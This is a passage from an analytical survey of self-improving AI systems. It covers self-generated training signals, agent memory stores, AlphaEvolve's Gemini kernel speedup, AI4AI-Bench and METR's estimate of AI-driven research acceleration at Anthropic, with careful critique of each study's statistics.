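Rahman and colleagues made voting work for a Llama model by first fine-tuning it on correct solutions that spelled out the reasoning. The gains were modest, but became much larger when they also pretrained the model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. Other researchers ask for agreement across reworded versions of a question, or watch for correct answers disappearing from the vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers. Preventing a collapse may also be easier than reversing one. In a small test with multiple-choice answers,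 *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) found settings in which a bonus for varied answers kept a model from collapsing but could not restore one that already had.

### When there is no answer to vote on

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Two research reports will never match word for word, so a model that trains on writing them needs a judge. If the judge never changes, the solver can learn only the differences in quality that the judge can already detect.

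*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the challenger and the solver. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so it learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. For example, the judge learns to prefer an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks over one that the solver wrote in a single attempt, although the assembled answer is not guaranteed to be better.

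J-Zero kept improving through ten rounds, while R-Zero and another system in the same tests declined after two. On tasks without checkable answers, J-Zero beat them by an average of eight points. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle needs qualification because the judge starts as a reward model that other researchers had already trained to score answers.

### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision over two cycles

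In Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS), from October 2026, one model does the work, judges it and looks for better ways to organize it. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.6-27B on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy that GPT-5.5 had written.

For each task, the model writes a workflow, a plan that divides the job among several copies of itself and specifies what each must report. After the copies carry out the plan, the model compares the result with its best so far and revises the workflow. It then runs the best workflow 18 times, ranks the results, and trains on the records of the top 15. The training prompts leave out the workflow, so the model has to learn to organize the work without being given one. The first cycle used 119 records from eight tasks, and the second repeated the process with the updated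 model.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results, and their verdicts played no part in the training.

| Measure | Base model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the base model, three held-out tasks | – | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Agreement of the model's verdicts with the outside judges | 73% | 91% | 93% |
| Runs that delegate work without a workflow | 1 of 110 | 48 of 110 | 87 of 110 |
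| Papers delivered on MLR-Bench | 31 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Average score of the delivered papers (out of 10) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The 69.9% is probably a real improvement, but the 53.9% from the first cycle could be chance. It comes from 30 pairs of outputs, each judged six times, and the trained model won a majority of verdicts on only one of the three tasks. If each pair counts once, the standard error is about nine points.

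On MLR-Bench, where an agent carries out a machine-learning project and writes a paper, the overall score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 because the model finished more papers, though the papers did not get better. Scores on the study's two coding benchmarks fell slightly.

Much of the first cycle's gain may come from the model learning to set up a team, which a prompt could also have made it do. Across 11 tasks, the trained model won 62% of comparisons with the base model. When Lee and colleagues instructed both models to set up a team, the trained model's share fell to 54%.

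Some evidence suggests that the model also became better at making improvements. Lee and colleagues had the base model carry out workflows written by the base model and by the first-cycle model, and the first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. This is close to a swap test, but eight of the 12 tasks had been a source of training data, and each model had used its own weights to carry out and judge its workflows while developing them.

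Lee and colleagues write that the method enables "continuous, recursive bootstrapping" and point out that the second cycle gained more than the first. The second-cycle model won 60.8% of comparisons with its predecessor, while the first-cycle model won 53.9% against the base model. With so few tasks, a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance, and two cycles are too few to establish a trend. R-Zero's 4B model improved for three rounds, then lost 2.6 points in the fourth.

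## Agents that reuse stored experience

R-Zero and MASS turn a model's past work into new weights. An agent can also keep records of what it has done and leave its weights and code unchanged. Adding a record overwrites nothing, so this avoids the kind of forgetting that SEAL's weight updates caused. However, the agent has to find the right record later and use it well.

### Successful attempts as worked examples

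*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested a simple version of this idea, in which an agent saves every successful attempt and later sees similar ones as examples. The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, plans longer tasks in advance, and then repeatedly observes, reasons and acts. Each stored attempt contains the goal, any plan, and every observation, thought and action. The agent discards failed attempts because it is hard to tell which of their steps were bad.

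An agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, might have to heat a potato and put it on a table. The program converts the goal and the plan into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the six stored attempts that match best, perhaps including one about heating an apple. When the agent reasons that it now needs the microwave, the program finds the most similar thought in each of those attempts and copies about five steps around it into the prompt. It searches again at every step, so the agent sees examples of finding objects while it looks for the potato and examples of using the microwave once it has the potato.

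When Sarukkai and colleagues ran the same procedure five times, some databases turned out much better than others, because an early success influences many later attempts. They tried two ways of using this variation.

The first method selects whole databases. Five copies of the agent each build their own database. After 10 tasks, then after 20, 40 and so on, the program deletes the database with the lowest recent success rate and puts a copy of the best one in its place.

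The second selects single examples. Each stored attempt τ gets a score,

Q(τ) = Σ o(i) · f(i) / Σ f(i),

where f(i) is how often the program retrieved τ during task i, and o(i) is 1 if the agent solved that task and 0 if not. If the program retrieved an attempt four times in one solved task, three times in another, and once in a failed one, Q is 7/8. For each training task, the final database keeps only the attempt with the highest Q from all five databases. An example that mostly comes up in easy tasks will look good on this measure, but comparing only attempts at the same task removes much of that bias. The score does seem to carry information. On ALFWorld and Wordcraft, databases built from the highest-scoring attempts did better at every size than databases built from the lowest-scoring ones.

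### Gains and their growth with the store

The other two benchmarks are InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database, and Wordcraft, where it combines elements to make a target element. All the test tasks are held out, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Version | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few human examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
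| Every success stored | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With selection of databases | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With selection of examples | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| With both | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Human examples only, pass@3 | 92% | 80% | 64% |

Storing every success raised the agent's score about as much as giving the original agent two or three attempts at each task, but the improved agent needs only one attempt. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did not include this control comparison. Switching the original agent to the larger GPT-4o also raised its ALFWorld score to 88%, so on that benchmark storing successes roughly made up for using a smaller model. Selection added a few more points but required five times as many model calls during training.

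On ALFWorld, the score rose from 73% to 84% after the first 100 training tasks, but the next 3,400 added only five points. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that when the store is large, the agent retrieves each new example less often, so the example influences fewer decisions.

They describe the process as a positive feedback loop, since a better agent solves more tasks and therefore stores more examples. They did not test how much this feedback contributes, which would require a run in which the original agent collects all the examples without using the growing store. The effect is probably small. If training tasks are about as hard as test tasks, the original agent would have stored about 2,550 successes from 3,500 tasks, and an agent that solved 89% throughout would have stored about 3,100. The last few thousand examples added five points, so another 550 would matter little unless they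 were unusually useful because they came from harder tasks.

People supplied the training tasks, a reliable success signal and the first examples (18 for ALFWorld, 10 for InterCode-SQL and a handful for Wordcraft). On Wordcraft, an agent that started with no stored examples did worse than one that started with them, even after 4,000 training tasks.

### ReasoningBank and one web task

*ReasoningBank*, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, removed the need for a reliable success signal. Its agent judges its own attempts and stores short lessons for later use. The researchers, many of them at Google, released the system in September 2025.

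One of its tasks, from the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, asks for the date of a customer's first purchase at an online shop. Without memory, the agent looks at the "Recent Orders" table and reports the latest purchase. With ReasoningBank, the task goes through five steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The program finds the past task whose wording is most similar and adds its lessons, at most three, to the prompt. Here they point the agent towards the full order history.
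2. **Act.** The prompt asks the agent to discuss at each step whether it wants to use each lesson. The agent opens the full history and finds the earliest order.
3. **Judge.** The same model reads the question, the actions, the final page and the answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
4. **Extract.** The model writes up to three new lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. After a success, the prompt asks why the approach worked. After a failure, it asks what went wrong and how to prevent it. Lessons should not depend on a particular website or question.
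5. **Store.** The program adds the new lessons to the store. It never merges or deletes any.

Every task therefore tests the agent and gives it lessons for later tasks. Unlike the previous system, this one has no separate training and test sets, so its score is an average over the whole learning period.

### Web and software results

The table compares ReasoningBank with a memoryless agent and with Synapse, an older method that puts a whole successful attempt into the prompt. In the last column, the agent tries each task five times and learns from all five attempts, but only one, picked at random, counts towards the score.

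| Benchmark and model | No memory | Synapse | ReasoningBank | With five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% | 48.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% | – |

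ReasoningBank came out ahead in every comparison, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck, though the SWE-bench gains of 23 and 17 tasks out of 500 could each be chance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it also reduced the steps per WebArena task from 9.7 to 8.3. In the researchers' breakdown, total token use rose by only about 4%, partly because shorter attempts offset about two-fifths of the tokens used to judge attempts and write lessons.

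Ouyang and colleagues emphasize the gain on tasks that involve several websites, since these should require more general lessons. But there are only 29 such tasks, and each model completed one or two more of them with memory than without. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, the share of fully correct tasks on unfamiliar kinds of website rose from 1.0% to 1.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Lessons from failures seem to help. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures added, a difference of six tasks. Adding failures to another method, Agent Workflow Memory, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. ReasoningBank's written lessons can tell the agent what to avoid, but Agent Workflow Memory stores routines for the agent to follow, and a failed attempt is a poor source of those.

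Extra attempts help partly because they produce better lessons. The model compares its five attempts at a task before writing any lessons, so it can look for what the successful ones had in common. On the shopping tasks, the score of a randomly picked attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. When the model itself chose the best attempt, the score was 55.1%, compared with 42.2% for the same procedure without memory. At least one of the five attempts was correct on 62.1% of tasks, so on about 7% of tasks the model produced a correct attempt but chose a wrong one.

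### Whole attempts or distilled lessons

The comparison with Synapse favours lessons over replay, but it is a weak test of replay because Synapse retrieves only one whole attempt per task, whereas Sarukkai and colleagues' agent looks for several short excerpts at every step. They compared their agent with AutoGuide, which converts attempts into written rules. After 100 ALFWorld tasks, their agent scored 84% and AutoGuide 79%, but the two ran on different models.

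*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In the table, "similar records" means searching a store of past cases by meaning. The percentages combine all tasks of each kind.

| Kind of task | No memory | Similar records | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (200 tasks) | 45.0% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Web search (270 tasks) | 65.9% | 70.0% | 75.6% |
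| Simulated household (200 tasks) | 67.5% | 75.5% | 76.0% |

Both kinds of memory helped, and either one alone gave most of the benefit. Lessons beat the other kind by 15 tasks in web search, but by only six in software tool use and one in household tasks. The model also matters, as Gemini 3 Flash scored 69.5% on the tool tasks without any memory.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same choice with newer models. Their agents work through 100 tasks in one field, such as law or finance, and learn their grade after each. One version writes and revises "skills", which are reusable instructions in separate files. Another only keeps the earlier tasks and feedback in its context. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that started afresh on every task averaged 0.469, those with skills 0.582, and those with the earlier tasks and feedback in context 0.585.

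Although the averages were equal, skills did as well or better on questions with one exact answer, while the plain record usually did better on open-ended ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that written procedures can make an agent stick too closely to its earlier solutions. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that learned skills help on tasks with a clear, reusable workflow but work poorly on open-ended ones. They also found that stronger models do not consistently write better skills.

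### From the store into the weights

Stored attempts can also serve as training data. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their best databases, then ran it without retrieving any examples. It scored 96% on ALFWorld, 79% on InterCode-SQL and 74% on Wordcraft. The original model scored 93%, 82% and 69% when it retrieved examples from the same databases. Neither method is clearly better, though the fine-tuned model uses much shorter prompts.

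*RLEP* (2025) describes a way to reuse successful attempts during reinforcement learning. After an initial training run, the model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts that reach a verified correct answer go into a pool. A second run then mixes new attempts at a problem with successes from the pool and compares them all.

The stored successes matter most when every fresh attempt fails. Methods of this kind reinforce an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If eight fresh attempts all earn 0, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. Adding two stored successes, each with a reward of 1, raises the average to 0.2, so each success is 0.8 above average. The pool can therefore keep the model from losing a solution it once found, but it contains nothing for problems that the earlier model never solved.

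### Wrong lessons and a growing store

ReasoningBank's judge correctly labelled about 72.7% of the shopping attempts as successes or failures. Errors at that rate do more harm on hard tasks, where the agent fails more often. If the judge is right 73% of the time for both successes and failures, and the agent solves 40% of its tasks, then 36% of the attempts labelled as successes are really failures. If the agent solves only 20%, that share rises to 60%, so most of the stored advice about what works comes from failed attempts.

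Ouyang and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge with correct labels and flipping some at random. Scores were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were right and highest when all were. They conclude that the method is robust to errors, but the content of the lessons may also matter less than it seems. *Hippo* (2026) cites an experiment that replaced the stored lessons in ReasoningBank and other systems with meaningless symbols and found that success did not consistently fall. The instruction to discuss each lesson before acting might help by itself, since it makes the agent reason first.

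Errors can also spread, because an agent that imitates a bad record may store another one like it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared rules for adding records to a driving agent's memory. Agents that stored everything, or filtered only coarsely, fell further and further behind a version that retrieved error-free records. An agent with strict filtering started slowly but overtook the error-free version after about 2,000 runs.

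An agent can store bad lessons even when its past attempts are labeled correctly. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, gave ReasoningBank the true result of every task and still found bad advice in the store. The model that wrote the lessons was not told that the agent could use only a browser, so it often recommended calling a website's API.

There is less direct evidence about the size of the store. ReasoningBank scored 49.7% on the shopping tasks with lessons from one past task in the prompt, 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four. This shows the harm from retrieving too much, but doesn't test the effect of storing too much. Guan and colleagues found that the weakest of their models, GPT-4o, built larger skill libraries than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Sarukkai and colleagues' agent, however, generally kept improving as its store grew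 to thousands of attempts. Its records came from successes that the environment had confirmed, so a large store may be harmless when its contents are good.

### Similar tasks in a convenient order

Memory should help most when tasks repeat, as they do in most of these tests. Wang and colleagues, for instance, built a separate memory for each group of tool tasks, such as travel booking, and tested it on the same group. They also built memories in one setting and froze them for use in another. The benefits carried over fairly reliably between tool settings, but between kinds of household task the frozen memory often made no difference or hurt performance.

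Their claim that memory helps with difficult tasks and can hurt with easy ones is weaker. For questions that depend on newly supplied knowledge, they sorted the material into three levels by DeepSeek-V3.2's score without memory, which was 52.1% on the easy level and 0% on the hard one. Even without memory, a second run would probably score lower on the easy level and higher on the hard one, because some of the original results were luck. The average across the three levels avoids this problem. It was 21.6% without memory, 21.5% with ReasoningBank and 23.9% with similar records, so memory made little difference overall.

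The order of the tasks matters too. WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard, which lets an agent fill its store with successes before it needs them. In Ye and colleagues' tests with GPT-5-mini, ReasoningBank raised the average score over three runs from 54.8% to 56.3%, which could be chance. When they shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Giving the model that writes the lessons better information, such as detailed grading criteria and a description of what the agent can do, closed 31% of that gap. Guan and colleagues deliberately arranged their tasks from easy to hard, so their gains also come from favourable conditions.

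Another reason for the small gain in Ye and colleagues' study is the stronger baseline. GPT-5-mini without memory already did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ReasoningBank on the same 684 tasks. Advice such as checking the full order history helps less when the model would have checked it anyway.

In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would gain more from extra steps than from memory. They allowed a plain agent 15 steps per task and agents with memory 10. On WebArena, the plain agent beat ReasoningBank by five to eight points with each of three models, and used fewer tokens with two of them. On a set of office tasks, the two agents tied.

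That comparison puts ReasoningBank at a disadvantage, because its original tests allowed up to 30 steps. Hajimiri and colleagues also removed duplicate text from the web pages the plain agent read, to save tokens for more steps. They argue that a longer limit for the memory agents would only have made them more expensive. Running both agents with 15 steps and the same shortened pages would have shown how much the lessons themselves add.

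## AlphaEvolve and the training of the model behind the agent

Nearly all the systems so far start from a foundation model that other people have trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its tools and SEAL can fine-tune a copy of its model, but neither affects how the next foundation model is made. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does affect this to a small extent, because one of the programs it improved helps to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

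### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions are programs that a computer can score. The user supplies written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is the code that does the scoring. The loop in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) then runs as follows:

1. The system takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
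2. Two Gemini models propose changes. The faster one, Flash, supplies many ideas, and the stronger one, Pro, supplies better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program, checks it and scores it.
4. The best programs go into the database, which supplies the material for the next prompts.

The database also has to preserve some variety, or the search would soon produce copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard ways to do this. One divides the programs into separate populations, and the other groups them by features such as length and keeps the best program in each group.

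The DGM's archive has a similar purpose, but it holds versions of the agent, whereas AlphaEvolve's database holds solutions to the user's problem. A better solution doesn't normally make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next one unless the solution is something AlphaEvolve depends on, such as the software that trains Gemini.

### Why a 23% gain became a 1% saving

Training Gemini involves multiplying matrices that are too large for a chip to handle in one piece, so the kernel for this calculation divides the work into parts. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

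The difference arises because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If it takes up a share f of that time and becomes s times as fast, the total saving is

saving = f · (1 − 1/s).

With a speedup of s = 1.23, the kernel takes about 19% less time. Since this reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel's original share of that time, f, was about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

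The loop is a weak form of self-improvement, though 1% of the cost of training Gemini is still a lot of money. If every new Gemini trained 1% faster than the last, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time. The same kernel can't keep getting faster, either. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, point out that no kernel can run faster than the chip's processing speed and memory allow. A faster kernel also does the same calculation, so the resulting model is no better at writing programs unless Google uses the saved time for more training.

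The saving in engineers' time may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. People still have to choose the problem and define what counts as a good solution. The developers set up most of their experiments on more than 50 open mathematics problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

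A search for a better kernel takes days, but a full cycle of self-improvement takes much longer, probably months, because Google has to train a new Gemini with the improved kernel and then run AlphaEvolve on it. AlphaEvolve would also benefit from other changes made to Gemini in that time, so a better result would be weak evidence of the kernel's effect.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report published in May on the system's first year, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. According to the report, Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had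 already tuned Gemini's software heavily, leaving less to improve.

### Can agents improve the learning algorithm?

A faster kernel reduces the time the same training takes, while a better learning algorithm could produce a better model from the same computation. Every later model could use that algorithm too. Chi and colleagues argue that if self-improvement is to compound, most of the gains will have to come from better learning algorithms. Their benchmark tests whether agents can develop them.

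AI4AI-Bench consists of ten research projects. Eight have their own training algorithms, and the other two combine or shrink existing models without training. An agent gets four hours and one graphics processor to improve a project's code, and it can test its ideas on a substitute for the final measure that takes less compute. The researchers then run the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use. For comparison, they run the project's original code under the same rules.

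A result that matches the original scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Between those points,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 · (result − original) / (perfect result − original).

In one project, a model learns to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The original algorithm produces a model that solves 17.0% of the test puzzles, so a submission that reaches 54.9% scores 0.51. Any submission below 17.0% scores between 0 and 0.1.

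The researchers tested six systems, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for 29 configurations in total. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, meaning they made the project worse or produced no usable model.

The scale makes these results look worse than they are. A perfect score on the programming project, for example, would require a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to solve every test problem on every attempt, which no learning algorithm is likely to achieve in 12 hours. Human researchers did not attempt the tasks, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

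The average also hides large differences between projects. Sokoban and the pruning project, which removes 70% of a language model's weights, account for about 70% of the total gain above 0.1. The other eight projects average only about 0.124. These four show the contrast:

| Project | Original | Best submission | Configurations that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to play Sokoban | 17.0% | 100% | 17 of 29 |
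| Pruning a language model (prediction error, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 of 29 |
| Learning mathematics from a teacher model | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 of 29 |
| Fine-tuning a model to write code | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 of 29 |

The successes in the first two rows would not necessarily help train a better agent. The submissions that mastered Sokoban replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model on those moves. This works for Sokoban, but most tasks have no program that can supply the best move. In the pruning project, the original code removes weights once and does no training. One of the best submissions added two rounds of training after the pruning, so part of its gain came from extra computation.

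The last row is the closest to what a self-improving coding agent would need, and the agents achieved almost nothing there. The best result was 1.1 points above the original, and it may be partly due to luck because it is the highest of 29 results.

Chi and colleagues also examined what the agents had changed, using 263 submissions whose changes a language model could classify. In 141 of them, the agent adjusted only how the training ran, for example its length or learning rate. In the other 122, the agent changed how the model learns, for example by altering the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) or the source of the correct answers. The second count is generous because it includes changes to the training data, which the researchers elsewhere treat as separate from the algorithm.

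The 122 submissions that changed the learning algorithm averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Without Sokoban, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. This doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the higher scores, because stronger systems also made such changes more often. As reasoning effort rose from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the algorithm also rose, from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

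AI4AI-Bench gives an agent four hours to work alone on one project. An AI developer has many agents, far more computing power and people who can recognize a promising idea, so its research could speed up even if agents rarely invent a good algorithm by themselves.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026.

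METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

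The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. That figure may be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would come from the measurement.

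METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but think other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw the hidden evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Salvaggio (2026) says in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

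Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as a factor of two. In August, the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than that. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just below two but described a figure above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

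### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, just as the 1% saving came from a 23% faster kernel.

Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, software has to contribute three to raise the total from two to four, so software progress has to triple. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, a simple economic model gives

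software progress ∝ √(labor × experiments).

With the same number of experiments, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers who work faster use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

The two figures agree well, but both are uncertain, because one depends on an assumed formula and the other on people's impressions of their own work. The amount of code is not a good substitute. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculates that this increase would still imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code is as good and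 as concise as before.

### A laboratory is not an autonomous loop

The DGM ran for two weeks with a fixed model, fixed tasks and no engineer. At Anthropic, engineers direct and review Claude's work, and the company keeps adding staff and computing power. AI could cause most of the acceleration in such a laboratory and still be unable to run it. For example, if agents made every researcher ten times faster but couldn't tell which questions were worth asking, progress could almost stop without the researchers.

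Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says of this stage, "We are not there yet." Salvaggio describes a study in which agents worked on their own to answer research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but lacked judgment that people at a laboratory can supply, and they often persisted with approaches that had clearly failed when they should have started again.

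However, progress can accelerate while people still make the main decisions, if each model helps them build the next one sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public report.

METR compares one company's present with its past, and many things changed in between. A closer equivalent to a swap test would give some teams an older Claude and similar teams a newer one, with the same computing budget, and compare the models they produced. That would measure how much a better model speeds up work on its successor.

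## Independent tests of transfer, cost and side effects

METR studied Anthropic from outside, but most of the evidence about the research systems comes from their own developers. This evidence includes the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests with other models and AIDE²'s results on four held-out benchmarks. Other groups have since tested some of the same methods and looked at costs and side effects that benchmark scores don't measure.

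### Practice on one game, tests on another

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, compared three self-improving agents. Hyperagents was one. The others were ACE, which keeps a playbook of written advice, and AHE, which rewrites its own prompts, tools and code. The benchmark has six games, in pairs that mainly call on the same skill:

- planning: running a farm, and fighting battles with a deck of cards
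- reasoning: finding mines on a grid, and working out hidden rules in a text adventure
- exploration: collecting resources in Minecraft, and steering a ball through a maze

In each run, an agent practised on one game and revised itself after every new task, while its underlying model stayed the same. The researchers then compared its scores before and after practice on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. Pairing three agents with six practice games gave 18 comparisons for most levels of familiarity.

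| Test tasks | Comparisons with a gain |
|---|---|
| Practice tasks, repeated later in the run | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks in the same game, equally difficult | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| The other game that uses the same skill | 9 of 18 |
| Games that use a different skill (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

Gains usually carried over to new tasks in the practice game, and in most cases to harder ones too. In other games, the number of gains was close to the half expected by chance. All three agents got better at finding mines after practising on the text adventure, but slightly worse at the text adventure after practising on the mine game. Repeated practice tasks look worse than new ones partly because each repeat compares two versions from the middle of a run, while the other rows compare the first version with the last.

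The largest gains came in the battle game, where a score of 1 matches a plan found by the researchers' own search program:

| Agent | New battles | Harder battles |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.23 → 0.39 |
| AHE | 0.67 → 1.43 | 0.30 → 1.20 |
| Hyperagents | 0.60 → 1.43 | 0.23 → 1.31 |

AHE and Hyperagents both wrote a program that compares complete battle plans, while ACE only wrote advice about comparing them. That probably explains the difference, since such a program works on any battle with the same rules. Practice on the text adventure left Hyperagents slightly worse at it.

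Varied practice also helped in the battle game. Hyperagents scored 1.43 on new battles after practising on a variety of battles, compared with 0.77 after practising on the same one repeatedly.

Xu and colleagues' main measure is the share of the gap to a reference score that practice closed:

(after − before) / (reference − before).

In the battle game, the published figures imply that the reference score for new battles is Hyperagents' own final score, so its 100% means that it came first, not that it played perfectly. Small changes near the reference can also produce large percentages. For example, AHE's fall from 1.105 to 1.080 on new farming tasks counts as −34%. The Minecraft and maze tests use only five tasks each, so one task can change a result.

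Of the 915 changes in the study that survived to the end of practice, 88% were to prompts or memory, 12% were to other code, and none were to the improver, although Hyperagents was free to edit its own. In a further experiment, the researchers applied the Hyperagents method to another coding agent and explicitly allowed changes to the improver. Between 20% and 45% of the surviving changes were then to the improver. One such agent scored 1.33 on new battles, compared with 1.21 when the improver stayed fixed. This suggests recursive improvement, but it is a single comparison, and the ordinary Hyperagents agent, which had not changed its improver, did better than both.

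### The luckiest of 80 equal agents

Developers' own experiments often show gains shrinking in the same way. In 24 of the 114 studies Chen and colleagues examined, gains on the tasks that guided the search carried over only partly, or not at all, to other tests. In one case, developers switched off the protections against overfitting in their system, RRSI. The resulting agent scored 92.8 on the search tasks, the highest of any version, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the starting agent. The problem may be more common than 24 in 114, because most studies do not publish both kinds of score in a form that would reveal it.

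Luck can cause part of such a loss. Suppose a search produces 80 agents, as many as a Darwin Gödel Machine run, and tests each on 60 tasks. All 80 are equally good, with a 50% chance of solving any task. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.
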